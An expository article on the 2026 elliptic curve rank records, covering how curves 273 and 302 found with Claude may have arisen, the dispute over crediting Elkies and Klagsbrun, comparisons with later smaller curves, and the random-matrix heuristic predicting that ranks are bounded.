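The finders of curves 273 and 302 published the equations and the points. As posted in August, neither entry on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard described a method, and Elkies wrote on 25 August that Alpöge and Howell had not revealed theirs. Everything else we know about how the curves were found comes from one news article, a second-hand quotation and what we can work out from the curves themselves. Elkies and Klagsbrun, by contrast, have said which surface their rank-29 curve came from and how they searched it.

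### The model, the prompt and the time

Most of the known detail comes from Bischoff's article of 16 September. Alpöge and Howell used an internal variant of Claude that is not available to the public, and a "relatively simple prompt" was enough. Bischoff does not quote the prompt or say what software Claude ran, how much computing it used or how often Alpöge and Howell stepped in.

We can't tell from the simplicity of the prompt who chose the approach, because a simple prompt can contain a lot of mathematics. "Find an elliptic curve of rank at least 30" leaves every decision to the model. "Sieve the rank-17 fibrations of Elkies's K3 surface for high Mestre–Nagao sums" is hardly longer, but whoever writes it has already chosen the surface, the kind of family and the score. Alpöge and Howell knew enough to write either prompt.

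Epoch AI published an open-ended prompt with its own version of the problem. In it, Epoch defines the rank and asks for a curve with 30 independent points, but most of the text is about the format of the answer. The prompt doesn't mention a family of curves, a score or an earlier search. There is no evidence that Alpöge and Howell used it.

How long Claude took is also uncertain. According to the subheading of Bischoff's article, Claude beat the record "in days". The leaderboard's timestamps are three and a half days apart, but that is only the time between the two submissions. It doesn't include any work done before 20 August, and both curves may have come from a single search.

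Rank records have also come in quick succession before. In 2006, Elkies found his curves of rank 25, 26, 27 and 28 within ten days, all in one family. A searcher with a good family and a working sieve can find several exceptional curves at almost the same time. The speed of the August 2026 discoveries is therefore weak evidence of a new method.

### What Elkies ruled out

Elkies checked that neither curve belongs to the rank-17 fibration behind his 2006 record. This is the only direct test of where the curves came from. He doesn't describe the calculation, but he recommends using the j-invariant to locate known curves in the family, and the same invariant can also show that a curve is not in it.

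For a curve y² = x³ + Ax + B, the j-invariant is

j = 1728 · 4A³ / (4A³ + 27B²)

In the small family y² = x³ − t²x + 1, this becomes

j = 6912t⁶ / (4t⁶ − 27)

The example curve, y² + y = x³ + x² − 2x, has j = 1404928/389. If it belonged to the small family, some rational t would make the two values equal. Solving for t gives

t⁶ = 148176/11449

The left side is the square of t³. On the right, 11449 is 107², but 148176 is not a square, so no rational t satisfies the equation. The example curve is therefore not in the family.

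For Elkies's family, the same comparison leads to

64c₆² S(t)³ = c₄³ T(t)²

where S and T are the polynomials in the family's equation, and c₄ and c₆ are the two numbers computed from the coefficients of the curve under test. This is a polynomial equation of degree 24 in t, and a computer can quickly find all its rational solutions. Elkies has now printed S and T, so anyone can repeat the test on curves 273 and 302.

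His result also excludes the base changes of rank at least 18, because every curve in them is a fibre of the original fibration.

It leaves the other fibrations open, however. One curve can belong to many families. The example curve is not in the small family, for instance, but it is the member with t = −2 of

y² + y = x³ + x² + tx

Elkies does not mention testing the new curves against the other fibrations of his K3 surface, including the one used for the 2024 record. The new curves could come from one of those fibrations or from a different surface.

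### Clues in the curves themselves

The ranks suggest that the starting family already had many points. From a family of rank 17, a searcher would have to find 13 more independent points to reach rank 30 and 14 to reach rank 31. That is a little beyond what earlier searchers had managed. Elkies found 11 extra points on his 2006 curve, and he and Klagsbrun found 12 on the 2024 curve. Martin and McMillen's curve of rank 24 had 13 more than Mestre's family of rank 11.

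Without Elkies's equation, the best family available had rank 14. If curve 302 came from a family of that rank, it would have needed 17 extra points. The 2020 searches showed that curves become much rarer with each extra point, so a starting rank of 17 or more is much more plausible than 14, although the ranks alone can't prove it.

The size of the coefficients gives a rough idea of how far the search had to go. In a K3 family like Elkies's, c₄ grows like the eighth power of the numerator or denominator of t, whichever is larger. We can compare the new curves with the 2006 curve, which has t = −9529/5471:

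| Curve | c₄ | Eighth root of c₄, relative to the 2006 curve | Estimated size of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 record, rank at least 28 | 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ | 1 | 9,529 (exact) |
| Curve 273, rank at least 30 | 9.7 × 10⁶³ | 7.5 | about 70,000 |
| Curve 302, rank at least 31 | 6.2 × 10⁶⁷ | 22 | about 200,000 |

The last column assumes that the new curves come from a K3 family whose coefficients are about as large as those of Elkies's fibration. Nobody has confirmed this. Because the estimate takes an eighth root, it is not very sensitive to the size of the coefficients. If they were a hundred million times larger, the values of t would be only about ten times smaller.

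A search of all fractions with numerator and denominator up to 200,000 covers about 80 billion pairs. At the speeds that Elkies and Klagsbrun reported in 2020, their sieve would score these in about three days on one processor thread with primes up to 2¹⁶, or about four hours with primes up to 2¹³. Searching for points on the best candidates would take additional time. Even if the estimate is badly wrong, a thousand threads could score ten trillion values in under nine hours with primes up to 2¹⁶.

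So a team with a good family would not have needed an extraordinary amount of computing. Getting the family may have been harder, since Elkies had not yet published his equation when the second curve appeared.

Rubinstein reconstructed that equation with Claude and Grok, so Claude could plausibly also have worked out a high-rank family from the published theory. It is just as possible that Alpöge or Howell supplied one. Rubinstein's e-mail came a day before curve 273 appeared, but Elkies calls the timing a coincidence and doesn't connect the two projects.

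### The reported reverse engineering

By mid-October, somebody seems to have worked out how Claude found the curves. The evidence is a remark that the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo made in a YouTube video and that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 15 October. Lozano-Robledo called it unfortunate that someone else had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude". He said this showed that the curves had been found "by exploiting the work of other mathematicians like Elkies, and Elkies–Klagsbrun".

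In the quoted remark, Lozano-Robledo, a specialist commenting on someone else's result, does not say who did the reverse engineering, which surface the curves came from or what the values of t were. The claim cannot be checked without these details.

Those details would be short. Anyone with the equation of the family and two values of t could substitute the values and compare the results with the two curves, just as substituting −9529/5471 into Elkies's equation gives the 2006 curve. Finding the family from the curves alone is much harder, because it requires guessing a surface, computing its fibrations and testing the curves' j-invariants against each one. Elkies's August paper would have made this easier, because it gives an explicit equation for the surface that can be used to compute the other fibrations.

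Lozano-Robledo's remark is consistent with Elkies's negative check. The simplest explanation for both is that the curves come from another fibration of the same surface, perhaps the one that Elkies and Klagsbrun used in 2024. This would explain why Lozano-Robledo named both Elkies alone and the pair. But Elkies and Klagsbrun also published the fast sieve, so the remark would also fit if Claude had used that sieve on a different surface.

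### The dispute over credit

Lozano-Robledo's complaint is that the finders didn't acknowledge earlier work. Using such work is normal in this subject. Elkies and Klagsbrun's score, for example, goes back to Mestre, as they acknowledge in their papers. Howell's comment on curve 302 mentions no earlier mathematics. If the curves do come from Elkies's surface, Howell could have acknowledged that in one more sentence.

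Leaving somebody else's contribution out of an entry is harder to defend than withholding one's own work, because readers will credit the wrong people. In the finders' defence, a leaderboard entry is not a research paper, and record hunters have often kept things to themselves. Elkies withheld his equation for twenty years, and he and Klagsbrun kept their own rank-30 curve quiet for eleven months. But Elkies was withholding his own work, and his 2007 lectures explained where the 2006 curve came from and how he had found it.

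The complaint is consistent with a rule in Lozano-Robledo's 2020 student contest, which required teams to be able to explain how they found their curves.

Lozano-Robledo does not object to using Claude. Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026) say in *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* that they used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the literature, help write code and look for examples, and that they asked Claude for a referee report on their first draft. They add that they had the main ideas before they began using language models.

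Their paper credits the first curves of rank at least 31 to Alpöge and Howell, "with the help of Claude", and uses curve 302 in one of its main results. The acknowledgements thank Elkies, Klagsbrun, Ritik Jain and Samuel Li for making their curves public, and thank the institute that runs the leaderboard, but they do not thank Alpöge and Howell. The paper doesn't explain why, and it doesn't mention the reverse engineering.

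It is unclear whether Alpöge or Howell has replied to the complaint. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 24 November that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment on AI and authorship. That article covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the wider argument over credit but did not discuss the curves.

Howell's team did explain its October result on the cryptographic seeds. Anthropic posted a write-up, and Valsorda reimplemented the algorithm to verify it. The comparison with the curves is not quite fair, because the seeds could not be explained without giving the algorithm. A rank record can be correct without any explanation, so it is easy to publish one without saying how the curve was found.

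Sources also disagree about Claude's share of the credit. Howell lists Claude first among the finders. Lozano-Robledo and Elkies treat it as a tool, and Elkies writes that Alpöge and Howell found the curves and "also used Claude". The University of Zagreb record page leaves Claude out.

Howell's wording fits Anthropic's practice of listing Claude as the author of papers. It conflicts with the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, the declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to reserve credit and responsibility for people. It also warns that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Lozano-Robledo made a similar complaint about the curves.

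The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes a different view of authorship. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using difficult mathematics by humans. Gowers noted that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, and he thought this was right. By the same reasoning, Elkies and Klagsbrun need not be named as finders of curves 273 and 302, though they would still deserve a citation if the search depended on their surface or methods.

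David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta that an author has traditionally been someone who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions afterwards. For a rank record, anyone can check the points, which removes most of the need for an author to take responsibility for mistakes. But only the finders can answer questions about where the idea came from.

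### Whether there was a new idea

Epoch AI had set the problem of finding a rank-30 curve partly in the hope that an AI would solve it through "a useful new idea", since such curves seemed so hard to construct. It rated the problem "moderately interesting" and warned of a small risk that no curve of rank 30 existed.

Epoch AI now labels the problem "Solved (human + AI)", but wrote in its update that it is marking the problem as solved by AI. The label fits the known facts better, because two people with expertise in the subject were involved and nobody has described publicly what they contributed. Epoch AI did not say in the update whether the solution contained the new idea it had hoped for.

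The verifier checks only the curve and its points, so it could not have detected whether the curve came from a new construction or a twenty-year-old family. The hope for a new idea depended on the assumption that existing methods would not be enough.

That assumption now looks doubtful, at least for rank 30. Elkies stated that all earlier curves of rank above 24 came from his K3 surface. That presumably includes the rank-30 curve that he and Klagsbrun already had. If so, a searcher could reach rank 30 with that surface, without a new kind of family.

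How Claude reached rank 31 is less clear, because no curve of that rank was known before curve 302. Claude might have improved the search. Elkies and Klagsbrun suspected that the cut-offs in their sieve were far from the best possible, so Claude might have found better ones. It might instead have found a more reliable score or a quicker way to find the last few points. It might also have run the existing procedure on a good fibration and been lucky.

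The values of t would help to distinguish these possibilities. The 2020 sieve could score every fraction with numerator and denominator up to 10,000 in about ten minutes on one thread, so if t is small and the fibration is new, the choice of family mattered most. If t has seven or eight digits, the size and speed of the search mattered more.

On present evidence, Claude most likely found the curves by carrying out known methods efficiently. Lozano-Robledo's remark supports this directly, though it is second-hand, and the estimated computing needs are modest. No one involved claims a new idea in the public statements quoted here.

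If Claude built the family itself, it did something that Elkies had considered difficult and that had kept almost everyone else out of the search for twenty years. Claude's part may have been mostly programming and searching if Alpöge or Howell provided the family. Readers could tell which happened from the prompt and a log of the session.

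## How the two curves compare with those found before and since

Two curves of the same rank can differ greatly in size, and number theorists count the smaller one as the better result. By this standard, the two curves found with Claude were not the best known for long. Elkies and Klagsbrun already had a smaller curve of rank at least 30 but had not published it. By mid-October Ritik Jain had posted a curve of rank at least 31 with a smaller discriminant than curve 273, which has rank at least 30.

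### Discriminant, conductor and height

The discriminant of a curve is

Δ = (c₄³ − c₆²) / 1728

where c₄ and c₆ are the whole numbers that appear when we complete the square and the cube in its equation. For the example curve, c₄ = 112 and c₆ = −856, so Δ = (1,404,928 − 732,736)/1728 = 389. Most of the record curves have the form y² + xy = x³ + Ax + B, for which c₄ = 1 − 48A and c₆ = −1 + 72A − 864B.

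The discriminant depends on how we write the equation. Substituting x = X/4 and y = Y/8 turns the example curve into Y² + 8Y = X³ + 4X² − 32X, whose discriminant is 4,096 times larger. Comparisons therefore use the whole-number equation with the smallest discriminant.

The conductor N has the same prime factors as this smallest discriminant, but often to lower powers. For instance, the curves y² + y = x³ − x² and y² + y = x³ − x² − 10x − 20 both have conductor 11, while their discriminants are −11 and −11⁵ = −161,051.

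The third measure is the naive height,

h = ln max(|c₄|³, c₆²)

which is about 14.2 for the example curve. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard gives 442.0854 for curve 273 and 468.2771 for curve 302, and both figures agree with this formula. It also orders curves by Faltings height, a related measure that takes account of a curve's complex geometry.

Height and discriminant usually rise together, but the discriminant Δ is smaller than the height suggests when c₄³ and c₆² nearly cancel. On curve 302 they differ by 0.04%, so Δ is about 2,400 times smaller than c₄³/1728.

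A small curve of high rank is a better find because there are far fewer small curves. If the naive height is at most H, then c₄ lies between −e^(H/3) and e^(H/3), and c₆ between −e^(H/2) and e^(H/2). The number of possible pairs (c₄, c₆) therefore grows like e^(5H/6), so lowering H by 10 leaves about one curve in 4,000.

### The rank-30 curve from 2025

Elkies and Klagsbrun found their curve of rank at least 30 in September 2025, and Elkies announced it on the Number Theory List, a mailing list, on 29 August 2026. Its equation is

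y² + xy = x³ − 12892599774455576272301592959047823530919513428112484011550x + 560755046348395412977088824999503890617558856687636981223935662848386484980312656296132

The leaderboard lists it as curve 398. MathWorld sets its conductor and discriminant beside those of curve 273, and its height follows from the coefficients:

| | Curve 398 (Elkies and Klagsbrun) | Curve 273 (Claude, Alpöge and Howell) |
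|---|---|---|
| ln N | 305.0 | 339.3 |
| ln \|Δ\| | 400.9 | 432.1 |
| Naive height | 413.0 | 442.1 |

These figures are logarithms, so the differences between them correspond to large ratios. The conductor of curve 273 is about 840 trillion times that of curve 398, and its discriminant is about 36 trillion times as large in absolute value. By the counting argument, there are roughly 33 billion times as many curves up to the height of curve 273 as up to the height of curve 398.

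By 29 August the published rank record was already 31, and the title of Elkies's announcement calls the results records for N and |Δ| at ranks 27 to 30. One of the other curves, number 400 on the leaderboard, has rank at least 28 and ln |Δ| of about 354.2. Elkies's 2006 curve, also of rank at least 28, has ln |Δ| of about 381.2, calculated from c₄ and c₆.

The same title mentions record class groups of cubic fields, with 25 independent elements of order 2 in the real case and 26 in the complex case. These are a by-product of high rank. The class-group bound implies that a curve's cubic field has a large class group if the curve has many independent points but units and bad primes contribute little to the bound.

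MathWorld gives no reason for the eleven-month delay. Elkies and Klagsbrun may have been hoping to reach rank 31 first, or collecting the smaller curves of rank 27 to 29 for a single announcement. Elkies had held results back before, including his curves of rank 25 to 27 from 2006.

The finders gave the September 2025 date after the rank-30 curve found with Claude was public, but there is little reason to doubt it. Four days before the announcement, Elkies described curve 273 as the "first published rank-30 curve", wording that would make sense if he already had an unpublished one. The two curves also differ so much in size that nobody could have obtained the smaller one by simply modifying the larger.

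### Eighteen years against three days

Press reports contrasted Claude's speed with that of mathematicians. Bischoff compared the years people had spent searching with the days Claude took. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, a German report on the same curves, states in its subheading that people had needed 18 years for the previous advance.

The figures do not measure the same thing. Eighteen years separated two announced records, while the three days are only the gap between Claude's two leaderboard entries. A fairer comparison uses the dates on which anyone first had a curve of each rank:

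| Rank at least | Earliest known find | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 May 2006 | 3 May 2006 |
| 29 | by August 2024 | August 2024 |
| 30 | September 2025 | 20 August 2026, with a different curve |
| 31 | by 23 August 2026 | 23 August 2026 |
| 32 | by 17 October 2026 | by 17 October 2026 |

People therefore went from rank 29 to rank 30 in about one year, not eighteen years, before Claude's curve appeared. Epoch AI marks its rank-30 problem as "First solved with: Claude", which is correct for published solutions, but an unpublished solution had already existed for eleven months.

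The case for Claude is stronger at rank 31. Nobody is known to have had a curve of that rank before 23 August. Elkies and Klagsbrun had a good family, a fast sieve and eleven months to improve on their own rank-30 curve, but they are not known to have found one. How much of that time they spent searching is not public, so their lack of a rank-31 curve does not show that the step was hard. The later step from 31 to 32 took less than eight weeks.

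Rapid progress is also less unusual than the 18-year gap makes it seem. According to the University of Zagreb history, the record rose from 6 in 1974 to 28 in 2006, an average of about seven ranks per decade. At that pace, the record would now be about 42. Even after rising from 29 to 32 in the summer and autumn of 2026, it is ten below that.

### Smaller curves by Jain and Li

Costa and Lozano-Robledo report that after Claude's curves appeared, Ritik Jain and Samuel Li found several curves of rank at least 31 with smaller conductors than curve 302. They print one of these by Jain, number 3900 on the leaderboard, and a curve of rank at least 29 by Li. Both are listed below with the earlier record curves and the later curve of rank at least 32. Where no source gives a discriminant or height, the value is calculated from the printed equation.

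| Curve | Rank at least | ln \|Δ\| | Naive height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkies, 2006 | 28 | 381.2 | 393.6 |
| Li, 2026 | 29 | 357.6 | 367.0 |
| Elkies and Klagsbrun, found in 2025 | 30 | 400.9 | 413.0 |
| Curve 273 | 30 | 432.1 | 442.1 |
| Jain, 2026 (curve 3900) | 31 | 404.2 | 416.4 |
| Curve 302 | 31 | 453.0 | 468.3 |
| Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026 (curve 4239) | 32 | 489.4 | 498.3 |

Jain's curve has one more known independent point than curve 273 but is smaller by both measures. It is slightly larger than the curve that Elkies and Klagsbrun found in 2025. Li's curve has a higher rank than Elkies's 2006 curve but is smaller. The discriminant of Jain's curve is about 10²¹ times smaller than that of curve 302, so Claude's search did not find the smallest curve of rank 31 that could be found.

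None of this necessarily means the search failed, because a team that wants the highest rank can stop at the first curve that sets a record. Alpöge and Howell posted theirs when the published record was 29. The leaderboard rewards smaller curves, so Jain and Li had a reason to look for them.

How they found the curves is not public. Costa and Lozano-Robledo give the equations and the credits but no method, and do not say whether the finders used AI. Dujella's *High rank elliptic curves with prescribed torsion* cites a personal communication for Li's 2026 results. AI may well have helped, since the burst of activity began in what Elkies calls "the AI explosion of the summer of 2026", but the timing does not show whether AI helped find any particular curve.

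The same estimate from the coefficients, based on Elkies's K3 family, puts the numerator or denominator of t at about 3,000 for Li's rank-29 curve, 21,000 for the 2025 curve and 25,000 for Jain's, compared with about 70,000 for curve 273 and 200,000 for curve 302. Using primes up to 2¹⁶, the 2020 sieve could score every fraction with numerator and denominator up to 25,000 in about an hour on one processor thread.

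If these estimates are roughly right, finding the small curves did not require searching an enormous range of t. Elkies and Klagsbrun had already searched the original fibration much further without finding rank 29, so the curves probably come from other fibrations, unless that search missed them. Trying many fibrations over a short range would be a natural way to find small curves, and it became much easier on 25 August, when Elkies released an explicit equation for the surface. But nobody has confirmed that Jain or Li worked this way. The estimates would also change if their families had much smaller or larger coefficients.

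The exact ranks of Jain's and Li's curves are less certain than those of Claude's curves. Even assuming GRH and BSD, Costa and Lozano-Robledo give only lower bounds, 31 for Jain's curve and 29 for Li's. Jain's curve has positive discriminant, so the November theorem on totally real fields would remove the need for GRH in a class-group calculation. The calculation for Li's curve would still need GRH because its discriminant is negative.

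### The curve of rank at least 32

On 17 October theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Elkies and Klagsbrun, now with Li, "have the record again". The curve is number 4239 on the leaderboard:

y² + xy = x³ − 28623928991398919165500467001947502452240040593445344054331428726899413x + 1636638097022027963025086119463360482368875730889253334875693440181143871885452358966522018914326964558817

Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent points on its curve. Thirty of them have whole-number coordinates, a much larger share than on curve 273 or 302, but this may only reflect which points the finders chose to list.

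Costa and Lozano-Robledo report that Hackfort has claimed the rank is exactly 32 under GRH and BSD. As with Jain's curve, they don't describe a method or any use of AI. Elkies and Klagsbrun took part, so the search probably built on their earlier sieves, but we don't know whether they also used a language model. It is therefore unclear whether people working without AI have overtaken Claude.

This curve is large for a modern record. Its height is 30 more than curve 302's, and the same rough estimate puts the numerator or denominator of t at about 750,000. Searching that far with primes up to 2¹⁶ would take about six weeks on one thread, or less than an hour on a thousand, plus the time needed to look for points.

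The record has not risen above 32 since. In October, theHigherGeometer knew of only one curve of that rank, but by late November Dujella listed a second, by Butler, Combes and Levav-Porat.

Number theorists have already used the new curves. Over a quadratic field, where coordinates can have the form a + b√D, a curve's rank is its rank over the rationals plus the rank of a second curve, its quadratic twist by D. Costa and Lozano-Robledo report a 411-digit D for which the twist of curve 4239 has rank at least 2 and root number −1. The total is therefore at least 34, which equals the rank of a curve that Elkies found in 2025 over the field with D = −3. Under the parity conjecture, which BSD implies, a root number of −1 means the twist's rank is odd, so the total is at least 35.

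Their paper also implies that curve 302 has root number −1, since the formula they apply to it requires that value. Howell's comment on the leaderboard did not give the root number, and knowing it makes Howell's claim of an exact rank easier to check with Bober's method.

### From entry 302 to entry 4239

The leaderboard's entry numbers rose from 273 to 302 between 20 and 23 August, or about eight a day. They reached 400 by around 29 August, or about sixteen a day. Curve 4239 was public by 17 October, an average of nearly eighty a day since late August.

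One search could supply hundreds of entries, because a single sieve can find many curves at once and the leaderboard also accepts curves of lower rank, so there were not necessarily thousands of people searching. The link to Howell's profile on curve 302's leaderboard page contains the user number 53. If the site numbers its accounts in order, only about fifty people had registered by then.

The names in Dujella's table of records for each torsion group give a better idea of who was taking part. The table has fifteen rows, one for each group that Mazur's theorem allows, and eleven of them include a curve from 2026. In five rows, every record holder is from 2026:

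| Torsion group | Rank at least | Record holders |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li; Butler, Combes and Levav-Porat |
| ℤ/2 | 22 | Li |
| ℤ/5 | 10 | Vurusan |
| ℤ/6 | 10 | Singh |
| ℤ/2 × ℤ/4 | 10 | Singh |

The records for ℤ/2 and ℤ/5 are two higher than the best ranks from Elkies and Klagsbrun's 2020 searches, and the record for ℤ/6 is one higher. Li also matched older records for three other groups, and Park, Firsching and Voznyy each matched one.

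Elkies, Klagsbrun and Voznyy had set records before 2026, but most of the other names are new to the table. For twenty years, very few people had been able to compete for the highest ranks. Within three months of curve 273, many more were competing, and neither Alpöge nor Howell held a record in any row.

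## What record curves say about whether ranks have a limit

Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves over the rationals have a limit. Henri Poincaré in effect asked this question in 1901, two decades before Mordell proved that the rank of each curve is finite. A new record raises the lowest possible value for a limit, but no single curve can show that there is no limit.

### How opinion has moved

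Early researchers expected ranks to have a limit, according to the history in *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (Park, Poonen and colleagues, 2016). André Néron wrote in 1950 that a limit was considered probable, although he later proved that some curves have rank at least 11.

In the mid-1960s, opinion shifted toward the view that ranks have no limit. J. W. S. Cassels found a limit implausible because the theory shows that only curves with very large coefficients can have high rank. If so, the low ranks of curves with small coefficients are no evidence for a limit. John Tate wrote in 1974, "I would guess that there is no bound on the rank." Mestre, who was then setting records, agreed in 1982, and Joseph Silverman calls unbounded ranks a "folklore conjecture" in his standard textbook.

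Park and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. The record rose every few years, and mathematicians had proved that ranks are unbounded when rational functions over a finite field replace the rational numbers.

Their own paper gave new support to the older view that ranks have a limit. It predicts that only finitely many elliptic curves have rank above 21. *On the ranks of elliptic curves with isogenies*, from the same year, describes mathematicians as split on whether a limit exists.

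### Replacing a curve by a random matrix

The prediction comes from a heuristic, meaning a model that treats something fixed as if it were random. Number theorists often do this with primes. Here, Park and colleagues replace each elliptic curve by a random alternating matrix: a square table of whole numbers with zeros on the diagonal, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. A 3 × 3 example is

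| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b |
| −a | 0 | c |
| −b | −c | 0 |

The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. This matrix always sends (c, −b, a) to zero, and its kernel has dimension 1 unless a, b and c are all zero, in which case it has dimension 3. If a, b and c are each chosen at random from the whole numbers from −10 to 10, there is a 1 in 21³ = 9,261 chance that all three are zero.

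The dimension of the kernel represents the rank of the curve. It is even when the matrix has even size and odd when it has odd size, so the model uses a matrix whose size is picked at random from two consecutive integers. Most matrices have the smallest kernel possible, so ranks 0 and 1 each occur about half the time. Number theorists expect the same of actual elliptic curves.

A larger kernel requires a coincidence. For a 4 × 4 alternating matrix with entries a, b, c in the first row, d, e in the second and f in the third, all above the diagonal, the kernel is nonzero exactly when

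af − be + cd = 0

If the entries go up to X in absolute value, this expression can be about as large as X², so it should be zero about once in X² tries. Park and colleagues prove the general rule. For an n × n matrix whose size has the same parity as r, the chance that the kernel has dimension at least r is about

(Xⁿ)^(−(r−1)/2)

With n = 4 and r = 2 this is X⁻², as in the example.

The same matrix also models the Tate–Shafarevich group, which measures how often descent produces labels that belong to no rational point. Cassels showed that the order of this group is a perfect square if the group is finite. The determinant of an alternating matrix is also a perfect square, which is partly why Park and colleagues chose alternating matrices. But they know of no natural alternating matrix that comes from an elliptic curve. They chose the simplest model they knew of for both the rank and the Tate–Shafarevich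 group.

### Where 21 comes from

The model needs a rule for how large the matrix should be. Write the curve as y² = x³ + Ax + B, with whole numbers A and B as small as possible, and let its height be

H = max(4|A|³, 27B²)

(This is not a logarithm, unlike the naive height used earlier to compare record curves.)

For curves of rank 0, BSD includes a formula for the order of the Tate–Shafarevich group:

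order = L(E, 1) × (number of torsion points)² / (Ω × c)

Here c is a product of whole numbers from the bad primes, and Ω, the real period, is an integral over the real points of the curve. Multiplying A by λ⁴ and B by λ⁶ multiplies H by λ¹² and divides Ω by λ, so Ω is typically about H^(−1/12). The other quantities should matter much less on average, so the order should average about H^(1/12).

In the model, the determinant plays the part of this order. The determinant of an n × n matrix with entries up to X is typically about Xⁿ, so Park and colleagues set Xⁿ equal to H^(1/12). Both n and X grow with H, but only the combination Xⁿ affects the prediction. The chance that a curve of height H has rank at least r becomes

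(H^(1/12))^(−(r−1)/2) = H^(−(r−1)/24)

Each further rank therefore makes a curve rarer by a factor of about H^(1/24).

The last step is to count curves. There are about H^(5/6) = H^(20/24) of them up to height H, by the same argument as for the naive height. Multiplying by the chance above gives H^((21−r)/24) curves of rank at least r:

| Rank at least | Predicted number of curves up to height H |
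|---|---|
| 1 | H^(20/24) |
| 2 | H^(19/24) |
| 3 | H^(18/24) |
| 20 | H^(1/24) |
| 21 | slower than any positive power of H |
| 22 | finitely many, however large H is |

For example, H^(1/24) is 10 when H is 10²⁴ and 100 when H is 10⁴⁸, so the formula gives 10 curves of rank at least 20 near the first height and 100 near the second. For rank at least 22, it gives 0.1 and 0.01, and these numbers shrink fast enough that their total is finite.

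Every entry in the table may be wrong by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of H, and the model does not determine this factor. Park and colleagues prove their results only for random matrices, and the claim that elliptic curves behave the same way is a conjecture.

The prediction that ranks have a limit is more robust than the number 21. If the Tate–Shafarevich group grew like H^c instead of H^(1/12), the threshold would be 1 + 5/(3c) by the same calculation. This is 21 when c is 1/12 and 41 when c is 1/24.

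An unrelated heuristic of Andrew Granville, which Mark Watkins developed, also leads to 21. It compares the number of whole-number solutions that one high-rank curve would contribute with the number expected from a whole family. This agreement is encouraging, but the two approaches differ for the quadratic twists of a fixed curve, where the matrix model gives a threshold of 5 and Granville's approach gives 7.

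### What the data can test

Most of the evidence for the model concerns very low ranks. The best theorem, by Manjul Bhargava and Arul Shankar, is that the average rank is below 0.885 and that at least 83.75% of curves have rank 0 or 1.

John Voight, one of the model's four authors, presented a much larger sample at a conference on 10 July, six weeks before the rank-30 curve appeared (Voight 2026, *Experiments and expectations in computational algebra*). He and Blair Butler took 10,000 random curves at each height from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁵ and computed their ranks by descent, assuming GRH for number fields. This took 12 years of processor time.

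Descent left about 10% of the curves undecided between rank 0 and rank 2. Voight's low estimate of the ranks follows the model closely, but at the greatest heights the agreement depends on the actual ranks of the undecided curves. At 10⁴⁵ the model predicts that only about 0.7% of curves have an even rank of 2 or more. If most of the undecided curves had rank 2, the true figure would be more than ten times that.

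Most of the undecided curves probably have rank 0. Christophe Delaunay predicted that about 29% of rank-0 curves have a Tate–Shafarevich group large enough to cause this kind of ambiguity. That would be about 14% of all curves, more than enough to account for the undecided ones. Voight, Butler and Edgar Costa are developing a faster statistical test based on the explicit formula. For one undecided curve, the test took 34 seconds and gave a result 4.8 standard deviations from the value expected for rank 2.

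We would learn little about rank 21 even from a complete success here, since experts already disagree about rank 3. Among the quadratic twists of a fixed curve by numbers up to D, published estimates of how many have odd rank of at least 3 range from about D^(1/4) to almost D. The matrix model gives about D^(1/2).

### Why rank 32 does not refute the prediction

The known curves of rank 22 to 32 do not contradict the prediction, because it allows finitely many exceptions and these curves are a finite list. *On the ranks of elliptic curves with isogenies* made this point about rank 28, and it also applies to the curves found since.

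The reply is logically sound, but the exceptions are far from what the simple model predicts. The rank-30 curve found with Claude has H of about 10¹⁹⁷. At that height, the model predicts that curves become about 160 million times rarer with each increase of one in rank. Without its undetermined factor, the formula gives 10⁻⁷⁴ curves of rank at least 30 near that height.

The usual explanation is that record curves are not random. Searchers take them from families that already have many points, and the model does not account for such families. Elkies has objected that the heuristic cannot be convincing until someone refines it to predict how ranks are distributed within these families. Park and colleagues report the objection and suggest a possible refinement, in which the chance that a curve in a family of rank r₀ has s further independent points should be about the same as the chance that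 an ordinary curve of the same height has rank s.

We can try this on Elkies's K3 family, where r₀ is 17. If the numerator and denominator of t go up to T, there are about T² curves. Their heights grow like T²⁴, so H^(1/24) grows like T. The expected number of curves with s further points is then about

T² × T^(−(s−1)) = T^(3−s)

This fits what mathematicians know about infinite families. For s = 2 it gives about T curves of rank at least 19. A quadratic base change already gives about T curves of rank at least 18, and half of those should have rank at least 19 because odd and even ranks should be equally common.

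The formula does much worse on the record curves. Elkies's curve of rank 28 has 11 extra points and T just under 10,000. For these values, the formula predicts about 10⁻³² curves, and allowing for the family's large coefficients would make that number smaller. But Elkies found that curve, and three more of rank 25 to 27, in his small search of 2006.

So either the undetermined factor must be enormous at these sizes, or the family must have some further structure that favours high rank. Either is consistent with a prediction about what happens as H goes to infinity. But the refined model does not explain the record curves, and they are not evidence for it.

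### What would count against it

An infinite family of curves with rank at least 22 would contradict the prediction, as Quanta Magazine pointed out after the 2024 record. The best known infinite family has rank at least 19. A few more curves of rank 32, or one of rank 40, would not contradict the prediction.

There may be an easier test among curves with torsion. Such curves are rarer, so the model gives a lower threshold for each torsion group. The table compares these thresholds with the infinite families that Park and colleagues list, as known in late 2017, and with Dujella's records from late 2026:

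| Torsion group | Predicted threshold | Infinitely many curves known with rank at least | Record rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 21 | 19 | 32 |
| ℤ/2 | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| ℤ/5 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| ℤ/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| ℤ/2 × ℤ/4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

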